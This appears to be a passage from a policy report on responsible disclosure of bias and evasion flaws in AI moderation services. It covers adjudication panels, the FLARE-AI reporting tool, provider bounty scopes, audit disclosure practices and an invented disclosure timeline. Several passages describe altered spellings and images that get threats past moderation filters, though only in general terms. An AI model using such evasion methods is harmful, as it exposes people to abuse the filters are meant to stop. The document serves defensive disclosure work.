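When a company rejects a report of an ordinary software flaw, the researcher can publish it and let others judge. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for ethical complaints about AI. A campaign group could collect 50 wrongly deleted posts from one political party and make a fair system look biased. A provider could also dismiss a sound report by claiming that its private data show no problem, which nobody outside the company could check.

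Under one proposal, providers would publish what each model is for, how well it should perform and which known faults they don't plan to fix. Researchers would submit examples and explain how the results break those commitments. If the provider rejected the report, an independent panel could examine both sides' evidence, including data too sensitive to show the researcher. The provider would keep the accepted examples and test later versions on them to check whether the fault had returned.

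The panel could settle some disputes about moderation quickly. If a report counted attacks on political parties as missed hate speech, the panel could see that OpenAI's hate category doesn't cover them. A service that wrongly flagged 11% of harmless sentences about Muslims and 3% of those about Christians would be harder to judge. Unless the provider had said how large a gap it accepts, the panel would have to choose a limit itself.

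Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. Participants received a description of a model's purpose and limits and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial is good evidence that people can run such a process, but weaker evidence about whether a commercial provider would accept a ruling against its own product.

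### One report for several providers

The same weakness often affects several services. In the 2025 audit, all five services had trouble with implicit hate and reacted to the names of social groups. A researcher who wanted to tell every provider would have had to find each company's reporting channel and describe the problems separately.

In a 2025 paper on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks), Longpre and other researchers proposed that reports of weaknesses follow a standard format, that companies accept reports about more than security problems, and that all affected providers receive the reports. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, puts much of this into practice. Its makers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and compared 12 existing reporting systems.

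The 12 reporting systems had little in common. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while one run by the research organization MITRE had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

People who report a flaw through FLARE-AI first answer whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Usually, a bias in a live moderation API has already caused harm, but someone with bad intentions could not use it. A new method of evasion can often be misused but has not yet caused harm. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

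The tool then produces a file that people and software can read. The researcher can download it or send it to chosen companies, coordinators and public databases. Only six fields are required, but developers told the team that they also need to know the model's version and how the researcher accessed it. Someone reporting a moderation error should add the categories, the threshold and the date, because the result can vary with any of them.

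It makes sense to send a bias report to every affected provider, since it contains little that needs to be kept secret. A report on how to evade moderation is more likely to leak with each extra recipient, so researchers should first check which services are vulnerable. In the 2026 image audit by Alecci and colleagues, the same simple alteration got far more images past Amazon's service than past OpenAI's or Google's. All three companies would have had reason to want the report, but Amazon needed it most urgently.

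Security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to write up flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It makes reports easier to send and process, but providers can still ignore them.

### What OpenAI and Google accept

Neither company's main reward programme appears to clearly cover biased or wrong moderation scores. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's security programme covers unauthorised access to data or features. SecurityBrief UK reports that the newer safety programme covers, among other things, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans.

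The safety programme excludes content-policy bypasses that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A method that reliably got threats past the moderation endpoint might qualify, but a bias against an identity term probably would not, because retraining a model is not a discrete step. The programme also excludes widely known problems, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, and researchers have written about this kind of bias since 2017.

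OpenAI also has a public form for reporting content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations. Longpre and colleagues list it as a channel for safety incidents, but their comparison shows no arrangements for sharing the reports with other organizations or making them public. The form is meant for people who use OpenAI's products, so it's unclear whether a table of false positive rates submitted through it would reach the people who train the moderation model. OpenAI permits the publication of findings, but that doesn't oblige it to respond to them.

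OpenAI does pay well for reports of some safeguard failures. In July 2026 it doubled the top reward in a private programme on biological risks to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher must find a single method that defeats a fixed set of safety tests. That is much easier to judge than whether one group's error rate is too high.

Google's AI vulnerability programme is mainly for security. When Longpre and colleagues examined it in January 2026, it accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and sent content violations to other channels. A toxicity score that is too high is closer to a content problem than to a security flaw, so the programme would probably not accept it. Asking Google to repair a fault in Perspective is almost pointless this close to its closure. Publishing the fault is still worthwhile because many studies will continue to rely on the old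 scores.

Companies could reward reports of bias, as Twitter once did with a bounty for finding bias in the software that cropped users' pictures. A moderation provider could run a similar bounty with a fixed set of categories and a minimum sample size, which would exclude most reports based on a few odd scores.

### What the auditors disclosed

Three of the main audits handled disclosure differently.

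| Audit | Notice to providers | Test materials | Offensive content in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, five services (2025) | Mentions none | Links to the code | Prints examples after a warning, with some slurs masked |
| *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Twitch (2025) | Contacted Twitch before publication | Links to code and data | Prints examples after a warning |
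| Alecci and colleagues, three image services (2026) | Mentions none | Says that it releases the experimental materials | Prints censored versions of the images |

The Twitch paper doesn't give the date of the notice or mention a reply. The tests ended in January 2025 and the paper appeared at a conference that July, so Twitch could have had anywhere from a few days to six months to respond.

The five-service audit mainly concerns bias and missed hate speech, so publishing it without a long delay is easy to defend. Hartmann and colleagues also used the paper to publicly urge Google to recalibrate its service. The case for advance notice is stronger for the image audit, because it describes alterations that anyone can make with ordinary software. But many of these alterations are well known, and the providers could have tested for them at any time.

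With almost no extra effort, each paper could include a line stating whom the team told about the weakness, when, and what the provider answered. Later auditors could then learn which companies respond, and readers could see whether a provider had disputed the result.

### Jigsaw's record

Jigsaw has dealt with criticism more openly. It published its own evidence of bias against identity terms and then ran a public contest on the problem. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues call this "rare among commercial providers" and credit Jigsaw with responding to researchers' feedback. Jigsaw also commissioned the multilingual version of HateCheck, on which Perspective did worse than a research model.

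Being open about the fault didn't guarantee that it would be fixed, since a similar one turned up years later in Jigsaw's multilingual model. But outsiders know about the later fault because Jigsaw's own researchers published it.

A competitor that publishes nothing can look better than Jigsaw because nobody has evidence of its weaknesses. Customers could reduce that advantage by asking every provider for error rates by group before signing a contract and treating a refusal as a bad sign.

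Providers sometimes argue that publishing details of a moderation system helps people evade it. In their audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the tension but cite Perspective as a working counterexample. Anyone trying to evade Perspective could try different spellings and watch the score, so documentation about raters or error rates would have given them little more help.

### Whether to publish the test itself

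Researchers also disagree about whether to release test sentences, code and offensive examples. The best reason to release them is that audits contain mistakes, which other teams could then find. They could check the code to see which categories counted towards a score, and read the sentences to see how many of the supposed errors are really bad labels. Providers also find it harder to dismiss a complaint when anyone can quickly repeat the test.

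The main objection to publishing weaknesses is that harassers could use them, for example by copying a list of altered threats that pass a filter. The Twitch team published its results on altered wording anyway, arguing that such methods are well documented and that determined abusers already know them. This argument is convincing for the general methods, but the team also compared six kinds of alteration on Twitch. Knowing which one works best saves an abuser some trial and error, though probably not much when the methods are this simple.

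Printing abuse can also hurt readers, especially members of the groups it attacks. They may come across the same slur in the paper, in a talk about it and in news coverage. Removing every example would make the paper hard to judge, because readers couldn't tell whether a "hateful" text was a threat or a tasteless joke. It is usually enough to print a few examples after a warning, with slurs masked where the exact word doesn't matter. The full set can go in a separate file, so that readers see it only if they choose to.

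Publishing test sentences also lets providers train on them, as OpenAI did with HateCheck. To detect this, an audit team can publish most of its sentences and keep a random fifth private. If a later model does much better on the public sentences than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. The team would have to run the private sentences on a service that doesn't keep or train on what customers send.

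How much researchers release should depend on what they found. For a bias test built from templates, they can normally publish everything, since sentences like "I live with two Muslims" can't be used as abuse. For tests of evasion, they can publish the success rates and a general description, then give the exact altered texts to the provider and, on request, to other researchers. They might refuse a rival or a critic, so a university library or data archive could handle requests under published rules instead.

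### An invented case from finding to publication

On 11 January 2027, a university team finishes testing a moderation API. It has submitted 1,000 harmless sentences about Muslims and the same sentences about Christians. The service flags 180 of the first set and 30 of the second. The team has also found a new way to alter spelling that gets 300 of 500 previously flagged threats past the service.

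The team spends a week repeating both tests and saving the responses. On 19 January it sends the provider two reports, because the findings should be published on different timetables. In the bias report, the team includes all the test sentences, the code, the model version and the settings, and states that it will publish on 16 February. In the evasion report, it explains the method, gives 20 examples and proposes publishing on 19 April, 90 days after sending the report.

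The provider acknowledges the evasion report on 22 January. It rejects the bias report as out of scope for its reward programme, so the team sends that report to the product managers. On 3 February an engineer replies that the team counted a category called "religion", which only identifies the topic. The team repeats the test without that category. The service now flags 110 sentences about Muslims and still flags 30 about Christians, which reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 8. The team corrects its paper.

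It publishes the bias results on 16 February, although the provider has asked it to wait until a new model is ready. Suppose the provider's customers together receive 10,000 harmless comments about Muslims a day. If the gap is the same for real comments, the service wrongly flags about 800 more of them a day than if they were about Christians. Waiting until 19 April would leave customers uninformed for another 62 days, and the service would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 extra comments in that time. Publication won't prevent all of these mistakes, but some sites will start sending such comments to moderators. The paper doesn't mention the spelling method.

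On 30 March the provider releases a new version. The team resubmits the 500 altered threats, and only 60 get through. It also submits 500 harmless comments with unusual spellings. The old version flagged 20 of these, and the new one flags 45. The repair has made evasion harder but also increased over-moderation, so the team reports both results to the provider.

On 19 April the team publishes the evasion rates before and after the fix, the rise in false positives and a general description of the method. It keeps the list of altered threats out of the public files because some customers still use the old version. If the provider had never replied, the team would have asked a coordinator for help and published a similar description on the same date, with a warning that the weakness had not been fixed. If abusers had begun using the method in March, the team would have warned customers immediately,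 because keeping the method secret would no longer have protected anyone.
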